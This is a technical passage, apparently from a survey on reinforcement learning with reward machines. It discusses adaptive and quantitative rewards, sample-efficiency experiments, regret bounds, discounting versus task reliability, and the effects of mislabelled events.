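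| Blue flag on step 10, then out of time | 0 | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Orange on step 16, blue on step 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
| Yellow flag on step 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The progression reward favours the nearer flag, although the agent then cannot finish. The hybrid reward favours the yellow flag, because the penalties stop sooner if the agent fails quickly.

The adaptive version corrects this during training. After a fixed number of episodes, the program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is too low, it adds a constant θ to the distance of every state that is at least as far from acceptance as the closest state the agent's policy reaches. This raises the reward for reaching the next stage. In the example, θ is 100, so the reward for collecting the second flag rises from 1 to 101 and the complete route becomes the best. At each update, the adaptive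 hybrid reward also reduces the penalty for waiting.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, with a large enough θ, finitely many updates lead to a reward whose optimal policy gets as far as any policy can. This guarantee is weaker in a random environment, because a policy counts as reaching a stage if it has any chance of doing so. A policy that completes the task once in a thousand episodes therefore counts as fully successful. The proof also assumes that the agent has found an optimal policy before each update.

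The experiments covered the office, a taxi gridworld, Water World and HalfCheetah, with tasks that were predictable, noisy or impossible to complete. They compared the method with QRM, CRM and HRM with potential-based shaping. The adaptive rewards generally led to better policies sooner, with the largest advantage in the impossible tasks. In the noisy office, however, QRM and CRM did better, possibly because the adaptive agent settled for a nearby coffee cell that made the rest of its route longer.

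The comparison on impossible tasks put standard reward machines at a disadvantage. The tests gave a point for every subgoal, but these machines give a reward only for completing the whole task, so agents using them had no incentive to earn those points. When Kwon and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each intermediate step to the comparison methods, performance fell in both environments where they tested this. The task was possible in both, so the experiment does not show how these methods would perform on impossible tasks with partial rewards.

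### Rewards for partly true propositions

The rewards described so far change only when the machine changes state, so they give the agent no guidance on which way to go while it searches for coffee. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lets a proposition have any value from 0 to 1. For a pole balancing on a cart, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians.

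"Not" turns a value x into 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the highest value over time, and "always" takes the lowest. A quantitative reward monitor stores the current minimums and maximums in registers and, after every step, rewards the agent with the formula's value times a chosen weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards, including those from other formulas, with 0 or a fixed penalty.

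Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor computes the formula's value correctly, but they do not prove that the best policy stays the same. Suppose "at the office" has the value 1 minus a tenth of the distance in cells, and the episode ends when the agent enters. An agent that stops one cell away receives 0.9 on every step, so its discounted total approaches 9 in a long episode with γ = 0.9, while an agent that enters the office receives 1 only once. The designer could avoid this by including the distance in a potential Φ(s, u) instead, because the shaping theorem also allows potentials that depend on the cell.

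The paper's product state includes the environment state and the monitor's state but not the registers, so two agents in the same cell can have different stored maximums and receive different rewards for the same move. The reward would be Markovian only if the agent's input also included the registers that affect it.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared quantitative monitors with ordinary true-or-false monitors and with each environment's handwritten reward. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over all training episodes. Five of the twelve environments show the range of results.

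| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.1% | 28.70% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false one in eleven environments, but not in Frozen Lake. It clearly beat the handwritten reward only in Mountain Car and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The largest gains over true-or-false monitors came in physical control tasks, where angles and positions naturally measure progress. In small gridworlds, straight-line distance can mislead the agent because it ignores walls, and Adalat and Belardinelli often found true-or-false propositions simpler to use there.

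## How many samples does this save?

In the main published experiments, agents that exploited the structure of a reward machine learned faster than agents that used it only as extra memory. No single figure sums up the saving, because it depends on how good the final policy has to be, how many tasks the agent learns at once, and how useful experience from one stage is for learning the others. On at least one task, the ordinary agent never did better than chance, so the saving can't be expressed as a ratio.

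### The gridworlds

Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 journal article by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which compares CRM and HRM with a baseline of ordinary learning on the product MDP. The comparison includes each method with and without reward shaping. All three methods receive the current machine state and the same task rewards.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs per method | Learning algorithm |
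|---|---|---|---|
| Office gridworld | 4 | 60 | Tabular Q-learning |
| Minecraft-like gridworld | 10 | 60 (10 random maps, 6 runs each) | Tabular Q-learning |
| Water World | 10 | 20 (10 random maps, 2 runs each) | Double DQN |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 20 | DDPG |

Double DQN uses two networks to reduce DQN's tendency to overestimate values. In the first three environments, one experiment used a single task, and another required the agent to learn all the tasks, switching to the next one after every episode.

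The four office tasks are to deliver coffee, to deliver mail, to deliver both, and to patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. When the agent had to learn all four, CRM quickly found optimal policies and far outperformed the baseline. HRM improved faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies, because its options don't account for what comes next.

When the only task was the hardest one, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still beat the baseline but by less, so part of its lead in the first experiment probably came from sharing steps between tasks. CRM uses every step for all four tasks, whereas the baseline spends a quarter of its episodes on each task and can't use the steps of a mail delivery to learn to deliver coffee. The experiments did not include an agent that runs the four machines side by side and updates only the current state of each. It would have been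 a useful control because it would share steps between tasks but not between stages.

The single-task experiments were new in 2022. The 2018 paper that introduced reward machines tested only agents with several tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that this led some readers to think, mistakenly, that QRM works only in that setting.

In the Minecraft-like world, CRM and HRM were much further ahead of the baseline, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless" there. Getting the gem, for example, takes five events in an almost fixed order, and an agent that explores at random rarely completes them even once.

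Camacho and colleagues reported a similar advantage in 2019. They compared Q-learning, QRM, and QRM with shaping on all the tasks in the office, the Minecraft-like world and Water World, with 30 runs per method in each. They paused training every 100 steps in the gridworlds and every 1,000 in Water World to test the current policy on every task. Their charts cover about 20,000 training steps in the office, 600,000 in the Minecraft-like world and 2 million in Water World. Both papers present learning curves but no overall figure such as "ten times fewer steps".

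The two papers use different settings, so their curves are not directly comparable. In the gridworlds, Camacho and colleagues set the learning rate α to 1, so each new target completely replaces the old value. This is efficient when every move has a predictable outcome, but in a random environment the values would never settle. The 2022 experiments used α = 0.5.

### How the score affects the comparison

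The two papers also measure performance differently. The 2019 score is the discounted reward for each task divided by the highest possible. The 2022 score is the average reward per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the change with an example in which the best policy takes 100 steps to finish a task and HRM's takes 104. The first row of the table shows HRM's scores in this example. The second row applies the same formulas to the two coffee cells described earlier, where the best route takes 9 steps and HRM's takes 13.

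| Steps: best policy / HRM | Discounted score, γ = 0.9 | Discounted score, γ = 0.8 | Reward-per-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 104 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 9 / 13 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The discounted score is γ⁴ in both rows because it depends only on the four extra steps, not on the length of the task. It falls sharply if the experimenter picks a smaller γ, even though the agent's behaviour in the example stays the same. The reward-per-step score is the ratio of the two step counts.

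The choice of score can decide which method needs fewer samples. Suppose the target is 95% of the best possible score on the 100-step task. HRM reaches this target when the score is reward per step, probably before CRM does, but when the score is discounted reward with γ = 0.9, HRM doesn't reach it however long it trains.

Reward per step has its own weakness, because the agents learn to maximise discounted reward. When moves have predictable outcomes and the only reward comes at the end, both measures favour the shortest route. When outcomes are random, the measures can disagree. For example, suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes either 2 or 22 steps, with equal probability. The second earns more discounted reward with γ = 0.9 (about 0.50 compared with 0.39), but it takes 12 steps on average, so it earns less reward per step. An agent that correctly learned to maximise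 discounted reward would therefore choose the second route and get a lower score.

A score of 1 also means different things in different environments. In the office, it means the agent matches the optimal policy, which the researchers computed in advance. In Water World, they could only divide by the best result from any run of any method, so a score of 1 may still be some way from optimal.

### Water World and HalfCheetah

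With neural networks, CRM again found the best policies in Water World, both for all ten tasks together and for a single task (touching red, green and blue in strict order). In the ten-task experiment, HRM again learned faster at first but did worse in the end. These results come from 20 runs per method rather than 60, with only two per map.

The two HalfCheetah tasks gave opposite results. In the first, the robot ran laps between A and B. By the end of training, CRM completed 9 laps per 1,000-step episode on average and HRM about 6, because CRM's robot learned to slow down before the turn, while HRM's ran at full speed to the end of the course, overshot, and lost time turning round.

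The baseline, plain DDPG, did not learn this task. An ordinary baseline run took less than eight hours, but Toro Icarte and colleagues let DDPG continue for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and its policy was still no better than random. With CRM the agent does learn the task, so no finite number describes the saving in samples.

The second task, a chain of points ending at F, has a six-state machine. HRM was clearly the best method and reached F in fewer than 90 steps. Each of its options ignores the next stage, but that does no harm here because running at full speed is close to optimal in every stage. CRM got the robot to F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. This was the only experiment in the 2022 article in which CRM did not end with the best policy, and the researchers had designed the task to suit HRM and be difficult for CRM.

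### Where shaping helped

The table shows how adding the automatically computed shaping rewards affects each method. The Water World column covers the experiments with all ten tasks.

| Method | Office and Minecraft-like world | Water World |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or double DQN (2022) | Better | Worse |
| CRM (2022) | Better | Worse |
| HRM (2022) | Worse | Worse |
| QRM (2019) | Better | No benefit |

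Both papers find that shaping saves samples for tabular agents that learn a single policy over the product, but they are not independent evidence because they share environments, several authors and the method of computing potentials. Camacho and colleagues called the Water World result counter-intuitive and left it for future research. The 2022 article confirms the result and reports no benefit from shaping in HalfCheetah either.

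HRM with shaping could slightly beat plain HRM with the right bonus for options and initial q-values, but under most settings it was worse. The dependence on initial values fits Wiewiora's result in the previous section, and the improvements in the gridworlds might also shrink or disappear with a different starting value.

### Computing time

Shaping takes almost no computation, but CRM and HRM make many more updates per step than the baseline. The table gives the average time for a training run without shaping.

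| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water World, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water World, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
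| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

In the gridworlds, the extra time closely follows the number of machine states. The four office machines have 12 ordinary states in total, and CRM took 11 times as long as the baseline. The ten Minecraft machines have 42, counted as in the section on machine size, and CRM took 38 times as long. HRM was even slower because it makes one update per edge rather than one per state.

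The ten Water World machines have 77 ordinary states, but CRM took only 7.5 times as long as the baseline because a graphics processor handles a large training batch in parallel. With a single Water World task, the running times of CRM and the baseline differed by about 10%. In HalfCheetah, HRM was the fastest of the three methods, so the number of updates does not explain all the differences in running time.

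In a fast simulator such as the Minecraft-like world, CRM saves time overall only if it reaches the target in less than 1/38 of the baseline's steps. Suppose instead that the agent is a physical robot, and one movement takes 100 times as long as a complete baseline step on the computer. Each step then takes 101 units of time with the baseline and 138 with CRM, so CRM saves time if it needs at least 27% fewer steps.

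### What the theory predicts

Theoretical bounds can show how the number of samples should change as the reward machine grows, whereas learning curves only show what happened with particular machines and maps. Most of these bounds are on regret, the total reward that an agent loses over its first T steps compared with an optimal policy. If the regret is at most C√T, the average loss per step is at most C/√T, which falls to ε after C²/ε² steps. Halving C therefore quarters the number of steps needed to guarantee a given average loss.

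*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that never end, in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward. It builds on an earlier paper, *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, which reported that the bound improves by a factor proportional to the number of machine states. The algorithm estimates how the environment responds to each action by pooling all visits to a cell, regardless of the machine state. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable model that fits the data, which leads the agent to try actions it knows little about.

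With |S| environment states, |A| actions and |U| machine states, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds for a deterministic machine are

- D |S| |U| √(|A| T) for UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns about every pair of environment state and machine state separately
- at most D |S| √(|A| T) for the algorithm of Bourel and colleagues.

D is the diameter of the product MDP: the average number of steps the best route needs from one product state to another, for the pair where that average is largest. For the same diameter, the second bound is smaller by a factor of |U|, so the guarantee requires |U|² times fewer steps, or 100 times fewer for a ten-state machine.

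This overstates the advantage in a gridworld, where an action can lead to only a few cells. Both algorithms have refined versions that exploit this. Between the refined versions, the general improvement in regret is a factor of √|U|, which corresponds to |U| times fewer steps, or ten times fewer for the ten-state machine.

The size of the machine can also affect regret through the diameter, D. In an example by Bourel and colleagues, the machine states form a ring, and the environment has only two states. In one of these, the agent can move one place around the ring in either direction. If the agent moves from one environment state to the other with probability 0.1 per step, the diameter is about 51 steps with 10 machine states and about 501 with 100, because the farthest machine state is halfway around the ring.

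The leading term of the bound therefore uses a more local measure that considers only the machine states the agent can enter on its next step. In the example, this measure is at most about 21 steps for both rings, so the advantage over UCRL2 grows by a further factor proportional to |U|. But the local measure is not always smaller than the diameter, even when each machine state leads to only a few others.

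Bourel and colleagues also prove that on some tasks, no algorithm can have a regret below the order of √(D |S| |A| T), even if the agent knows the machine and its rewards. This bound depends on |U| through the diameter D, which is at least 6|U| in these tasks. In the worst case, the number of steps an agent needs must therefore grow at least in proportion to the size of the machine, because an agent that shares experience between stages still needs time to move through them.

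**Machines with random transitions.** The same paper covers probabilistic reward machines, in which a label may lead to one of several next states. For example, a key card may start a washing machine on only 95% of attempts. If the agent has to learn these probabilities, the bound becomes

D √((|U|² E + |S|² |A|) T)

where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. The bound now contains a sum where UCRL2's has a product. With 100 cells, four actions, ten machine states and three relevant labels, the factor in front of D√T is about 201, compared with 2,000 for UCRL2. It would be 200 if the agent did not have to learn the machine's probabilities, so learning them adds very little.

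**Tasks with episodes.** Most reward-machine experiments use episodes of limited length. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, analyse this case for an agent that already knows the machine. With H steps per episode, the regret of their algorithm is at most of the order of

√(H |S| |A| T) + H² |S|² |A|^(3/2) + H √T

again without constants and logarithms. They compare this with √(H |U| |S| |A| T), the best that a general algorithm can guarantee for an arbitrary MDP of the same size as the product. The leading terms differ by √|U|, which again means |U| times fewer steps.

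The improvement comes from the agent already knowing the machine and having to learn only which cell comes next. Once the agent observes the next cell, the machine determines the next machine state, or its probabilities. Every visit to the current cell therefore reduces the uncertainty about the next cell for all stages at once. CRM uses the same fact, but none of these bounds applies to it.

The true saving over general algorithms might be smaller than |U|. Bourel and colleagues point out that, in their setting, the standard lower bound comes from specially constructed MDPs that are not the product of any environment and machine. A general algorithm might therefore do better than its guarantee on MDPs that are such products.

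In Lin and Zhang's bound, the number of machine states appears only inside a logarithm. For a building with 100 cells, four actions, a million steps and a 5% probability that the guarantee fails, the leading term increases by about 25% if the machine grows from 2 states to the 1,024 of the ten-errands task. For a general algorithm, it would increase about 23-fold. However, the ten errands would need longer episodes than a coffee delivery, and the episode length H appears in every term.

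These formulas describe growth rates and can't be used to predict the length of an actual training run. The leading term matches the known lower bound only when T is at least H³|S|³|A|². For 20-step episodes in the same building, that is 128 billion steps, while the office charts from 2019 stop at about 20,000 steps.

Lin and Zhang also ran experiments, with 16 runs in each setting. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims against a current, the reward requires visiting both ends of the river in sequence. With 5 positions and 10-step episodes, their algorithm had no obvious advantage over the earlier algorithms from Bourel's group, but its advantage grew with 10 and 15 positions and longer episodes. In a simulated warehouse, a robot has to fetch an item, which is not ready 20% of the time, and deliver it to a place that is occupied 10% of the time. Their algorithm beat a general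 algorithm run on the product, by more in a 5 × 5 warehouse than in a 3 × 3 one. Lin and Zhang gave each algorithm the same number of exploration settings to choose from, which makes the comparison fairer. But they varied the size of the environment and not the task, so these tests do not show whether the saving grows with the number of machine states.

The theoretical bounds are also for algorithms that explore systematically, whereas the Q-learning baseline in the 2022 gridworlds usually took the action with the highest estimated value and took a random action 10% of the time. An agent that explores this way may never complete a long sequence of events by chance. Counterfactual experience can give it a reward to learn from much earlier, so the practical saving can be far greater than |U|. In the lap task, for example, the baseline failed after 30 million steps even though the machine is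 small.

### Collecting experience before the task exists

An agent can also gather its samples before anyone has specified a task. In the first phase of Lin and Zhang's method, the agent receives no task reward. For each cell, it learns a policy that visits the cell as often as possible. It then follows randomly chosen policies from this set and records what happens. In the second phase, it estimates the transition probabilities from these records and plans for whatever reward function the user supplies.

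With G for the highest total reward possible in an episode, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most of the order of

|S|⁵ |A|³ H² G² / ε² + |S|⁴ |A| H⁴ G / ε

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of machine states, and the same data can be reused for every later reward machine. With a reward machine, the agent can plan exactly on the product MDP, so planning adds no error beyond ε. For other history-dependent rewards, the planner's error is added to ε.

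This would be useful in a building where users write new formulas every week, since a new formula would require computation but no new experience. The bound is too large to be practical, because with 100 cells the factor |S|⁵ alone is ten billion.

### Compiled machines and tests by other groups

The 2019 paper by Camacho and colleagues explains how to compile formulas into reward machines, but its experiments reuse the machines from the 2018 paper. The experiments in the 2022 article start from reward machines that the researchers specified directly. Both sets of experiments therefore test how well agents learn from a machine, not the whole process from formula to policy.

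If a compiler produces the same machine that a person would have drawn, the results carry over exactly. If it leaves duplicate states, the baseline needs more samples, but tabular CRM needs only more computing time. Two equivalent machine states that start with the same values receive the same CRM updates after every step, so their values stay equal.

*Skill Machines* does start from formulas, but the saving there depends on how many tasks share the cost of training the basic skills.

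Tests by other groups, described in earlier sections, show clear limits to the savings from CRM, QRM and HRM. Reusable options learned faster than QRM, DiRL handled specifications that HRM could not, and CRM had to be combined with HER when the goal was hard to find. Each group was testing its own new method, so its choice of tasks may have favoured that method. The results still show that beating ordinary learning on the product is a low standard for some tasks.

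That baseline also receives the same rare rewards as CRM. An engineer without a reward machine might write a reward that measures progress at every step, but the 2019 and 2022 experiments do not include this comparison. In four of the five environments listed in the previous section, Adalat and Belardinelli's agents did better with the handwritten reward than with a true-or-false monitor. Switching to a sparse reward machine may therefore increase the number of samples needed when a good handwritten reward already exists.

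## Does an agent that maximises the compiled reward carry out the task?

An agent that maximises the compiled reward does not necessarily carry out the task. Camacho and colleagues proved that a compiled machine gives exactly the rewards in its specification, but discounting can give a quick, unreliable policy a higher return than a slow, reliable one, so an agent with the highest possible return can still fail more often than it has to. The machine can also receive wrong labels, or the formula can leave out something that the designer wanted.

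### Speed against reliability

Suppose an agent with coffee can take two routes to the office. The slow route takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. The fast one takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.6. On both routes, failure means stepping on a decoration at the end. A reward of 1 on step n has a discounted value of γⁿ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.9 the expected value of the slow route is 0.9 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.12 and that of the fast one is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The agent therefore takes the fast route and fails 40% of the time, although it would fail only 10% of the time on the slow route.

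The slow route is the better choice when 0.9γ¹⁹ > 0.6γ, which requires γ¹⁸ > 2/3, or γ above about 0.978. If both routes were ten times as long, γ would need to exceed about 0.998. A designer who doesn't know the distances and success rates can't tell whether a given γ is high enough.

A penalty for failure can make the agent choose the slow route, but the right size depends on the building. In this example, the penalty must be between about 1.2 and 9. Above 9, both routes have a negative value, and the agent does best to stay where it is. A larger reward for delivery does not help, because it multiplies the values of both routes by the same factor. Nor does potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies for the discounted reward unchanged.

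Discounting has a similar effect on safe formulas. For example, the pair (−1 : F d) gives a reward of −1 once, when a decoration first breaks. A policy that breaks a decoration on the first step with probability 0.1, and never afterwards, has an expected return of −0.1. A policy that is certain to break one on step 50 has a return of −0.9⁴⁹, or about −0.006. The agent prefers the second policy, even though that policy always violates G ¬d.

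The return alone does not show how reliable an agent is. With γ = 0.9, an average return of about 0.53 could come from an agent that always delivers on step 7 or from one that takes the fast route and fails 40% of the time. To find out how often the agent completes the task, an experimenter therefore has to count completions separately.

### Does an optimal policy always satisfy an LTLf formula?

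An optimal policy for a machine compiled from an LTLf formula does not always satisfy the formula, contrary to the simpler claim sometimes found in teaching material. The two routes are a counterexample, because the task is easy to write in LTLf and the optimal policy fails 40% of the time. Even if the slow route never failed, its discounted return would be 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, less than the fast route's 0.54, so the agent would still take the fast route and give up certain success.

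An agent that maximises the compiled reward does carry out the task if every action has a predictable outcome, at least one policy satisfies the formula, and the machine gives a single positive reward for completing the task and nothing else. (A machine that gives a reward whenever an LTLf formula is true so far could reward the agent midway through an episode that ends in failure.) Any policy without random choices then either succeeds in n steps and receives γⁿ⁻¹, which is positive, or fails and receives 0. The best policy is the one that succeeds in the fewest steps.

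Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in *Skill Machines* so that the policy with the highest return is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. If the dynamics are random, as when a robot's wheels can slip, the two policies may differ.

Setting γ = 1 seems to be a simple fix. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 otherwise, the expected return equals the probability of delivery. The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues, which discounts only after a step that earns a reward, gives the same result for a machine that gives a reward only once.

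However, without discounting, the agent loses nothing by postponing the delivery. Suppose it can always reach the office from anywhere in the building. Every move then has a value of 1, including a move away from the office, so an agent that chooses arbitrarily among the highest-valued moves may walk in circles forever. A deadline prevents this if the agent's state includes the time left.

### Can different rewards close the gap?

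*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for translations that use the environment's states, actions and labels but not its transition probabilities. It calls a translation optimality-preserving if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It proves that no translation into discounted reward machines preserves optimality, even for the formula F b, which only requires the agent to reach b eventually.

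The office example can illustrate the proof. An agent with coffee can take a lift or join a queue for the stairs. Suppose the lift always reaches the office and the queue never moves. A correct machine must then give the lift a higher return by some margin. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that the lift has a small chance of breaking down permanently and the queue has a tiny chance of moving on each step. The agent should now wait in the queue, because waiting gets it to the office with probability 1. But the machine is the same, because it was compiled without using the probabilities, and nearly all of the discounted return comes from early steps, when the queue has probably not moved. The returns therefore hardly change, and the lift's is still higher.

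With the ordinary office machine and γ = 0.9, taking a lift that works 99% of the time is worth 0.99, while waiting in a queue that moves with probability 0.001 per step is worth about 0.009. The agent would wait only if γ were above about 0.99999. If the queue were ten times slower, γ would have to be even closer to 1.

The proof does not rely on a reward machine having finitely many states, so it covers every discounted reward that depends on the history. A larger machine or better-chosen bonuses would therefore not avoid the problem.

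F b is co-safe, so the result applies to co-safe formulas in general, with exceptions such as X o, whose truth is settled after two labels whatever the agent does. The compiled DFA is still exact, and the error comes from discounting the rewards when adding them up.

Alur and colleagues restate earlier results showing that, for any given LTL formula and finite MDP, some constructions preserve optimality once a parameter such as γ passes a threshold. But the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice users choose a large default value and hope it is large enough.

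*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls such methods "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, because they match the formula only as their parameters approach a limit that no actual run reaches. The paper credits the first such method to Sadigh and colleagues in 2014 and notes that Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it five years later, so even this weaker property is easy to get wrong.

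### Averaging rewards instead of discounting them

The limit-average return of a policy is its expected average reward per step as the length of the run goes to infinity. Alur and colleagues prove that, under this return, an optimality-preserving translation exists for formulas that require the agent to reach or avoid a state. If the task is to reach b, the machine gives a reward of 0 until b occurs and 1 on every step afterwards. A run that reaches b has an average of 1, because the finite number of steps before b doesn't affect the limit, and any other run has an average of 0. The policy's limit-average return is therefore its probability of reaching b.

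The same method works for every co-safe formula. The compiled DFA stays in an accepting state once the formula is satisfied, so a machine that gives a reward of 1 on every step there has an average return equal to the probability of satisfaction. The average requires this repeated reward, although it would distort a discounted return. In the example above, the slow route has an average return of 0.9 and the fast one 0.6, regardless of their lengths.

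Under an average return, a delivery next year counts as much as one today, so an optimal agent could spend months wandering first. Blackwell optimality avoids this by requiring a policy to be optimal for every γ above some value less than 1. With the machine just described, such a policy maximises reliability and uses speed only to choose between equally reliable routes. But finding such a policy again requires a γ close enough to 1.

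Formulas about endless behaviour are harder. Alur and colleagues show that when rewards are averaged over time, no reward machine that reads only labels preserves optimality for G F b ("b infinitely often"), because b can occur infinitely often but so rarely that it hardly affects the average. They left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could preserve optimality for all LTL formulas.

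*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an agent that maximises the compiled reward can carry out the task. Its reward machine tracks the state of an automaton for the formula and every transition the agent has observed. It uses these to identify regions of the environment where, based on the transitions observed so far, the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula by taking one prescribed action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a region and follows the prescribed actions. If the agent deviates, the machine gives no reward until the agent discovers a new transition.

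This construction works because no policy's average reward is higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and for every policy there is one whose average reward is at least as high as the original policy's probability of satisfying it. The best average reward therefore equals the best probability, and a policy within ε of the best reward is also within ε of the best probability. However, the machine is exponentially large because it has to record sets of transitions. If the user knows in advance which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

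Co-safe formulas don't need this construction, since the simpler machine preserves optimality for them, but they benefit from the paper's learning algorithm, which finds policies for average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses γ = 1 − 1/k and looks for a policy within 1/k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. In the two-route example, γ first passes the critical value of about 0.978 in round 45.

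In a real building, nobody would know to wait for round 45. The algorithm eventually finds an optimal policy but does not indicate when it has done so, and the paper gives no bound on how long this takes.

### What finitely many samples can guarantee

No algorithm could give such a bound for every environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, by Yang, Littman and Carbin, uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. For any ε and δ above 0, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return after N samples a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best. N may depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

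They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether the formula is true. F b is not finitary, because after any number of steps without b, the agent might still reach b.

Their counterexample consists of two environments that are almost identical. In each, the agent has two actions, and both usually leave it where it is. With probability p, one of them leads to the goal and the other leads to a place from which the agent can never reach the goal. The second environment swaps the two actions. The best policy always chooses the right action and succeeds with probability 1, but the agent can't tell which action that is until it has seen one of them have an effect. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

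N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever N an algorithm uses, some p makes it too small.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms in this pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a policy within 0.1 of the best in 90% of runs.

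Safe formulas have the same problem, as Alur and colleagues prove independently. Suppose an agent has to stand next to a vase forever without breaking it. If the vase breaks with probability 0.0001 per step, it will eventually break with probability 1, but it has a 37% chance of surviving the first 10,000 steps. An agent that estimates the per-step probability as 0 is off by only 0.0001, yet it will calculate that the policy succeeds with probability 1 when the true probability is 0. The same error hardly changes a discounted return, because most of the weight is on early steps.

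A co-safe formula is therefore learnable only if it is also safe, since a formula is finitary exactly when it is both. The coffee task is not safe, because the agent might wander forever without delivering. "Deliver coffee within 100 steps" is both safe and co-safe, so it is learnable. Writing the deadline into the formula would make the formula long and multiply the number of machine states. The program can instead end the episode after 100 steps and include the time left in the agent's state. With γ = 1 and a single reward of 1 for delivering, the expected return is then the probability of delivering on time.

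The table compares the options for the two routes.

| Return | Slow route | Fast route | PAC guarantee possible for this return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.59 | Yes |
| γ = 1, deadline of 10 steps | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| γ = 1, deadline of 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Limit average | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |

The guarantee in the first two rows applies to the discounted return, so an algorithm can be provably close to optimal and still choose the less reliable route. A deadline also affects the choice of route, but a designer can more easily judge whether coffee is still useful after 100 steps than whether γ should be 0.97 or 0.98.

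A user who cannot set a deadline may instead know the smallest nonzero transition probability. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that gives a PAC guarantee if the user states this probability, which puts a lower limit on p in the example. Another algorithm runs for a fixed time and reports the smallest ε it can guarantee, but that ε may be 1, which means no guarantee.

### When the labels are wrong

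So far, every label has been correct. Suppose instead that the coffee detector reports c in an empty corridor. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and no later label returns it to u₀. The agent then follows its policy for u₁, walks to the office without coffee and receives a reward of 1. If the detector has a 1% chance of such an error on each step, the probability of at least one error in 20 steps is about 18%.

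A missed coffee does less harm in this task, because the machine stays in u₀ and the agent has to fetch coffee again. A false d is worse because it ends the episode.

Errors that always occur in the same place are more dangerous than random ones, because the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose the detector mistakes a brown doormat beside the office for a coffee cell. The agent then gets the highest return by stepping on the mat and going straight into the office. Further training only makes it do this more reliably, because the program computes the reward from the same wrong labels.

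CRM uses each label, right or wrong, in its updates for every machine state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent takes one step in an empty corridor, where the best values in the next cell are 0.5 without coffee and 0.7 with it. The table shows the update targets for the correct label and for three wrong ones.

| Machine state | Correct label, ∅ | Wrong label {c} | Wrong label {o} | Wrong label {d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
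| u₀ (no coffee yet) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary Q-learning uses the target in one row, while CRM uses both. The false office label in the third column therefore raises the value of a corridor move for an agent with coffee, even if the agent has never held any. In the task with ten errands, one false report of a₃ affects the targets in all 512 ordinary states where that errand is still to be done. CRM spreads correct labels just as widely, so it does not increase the share of labels that are wrong, but mainly makes errors reach more of the table sooner.

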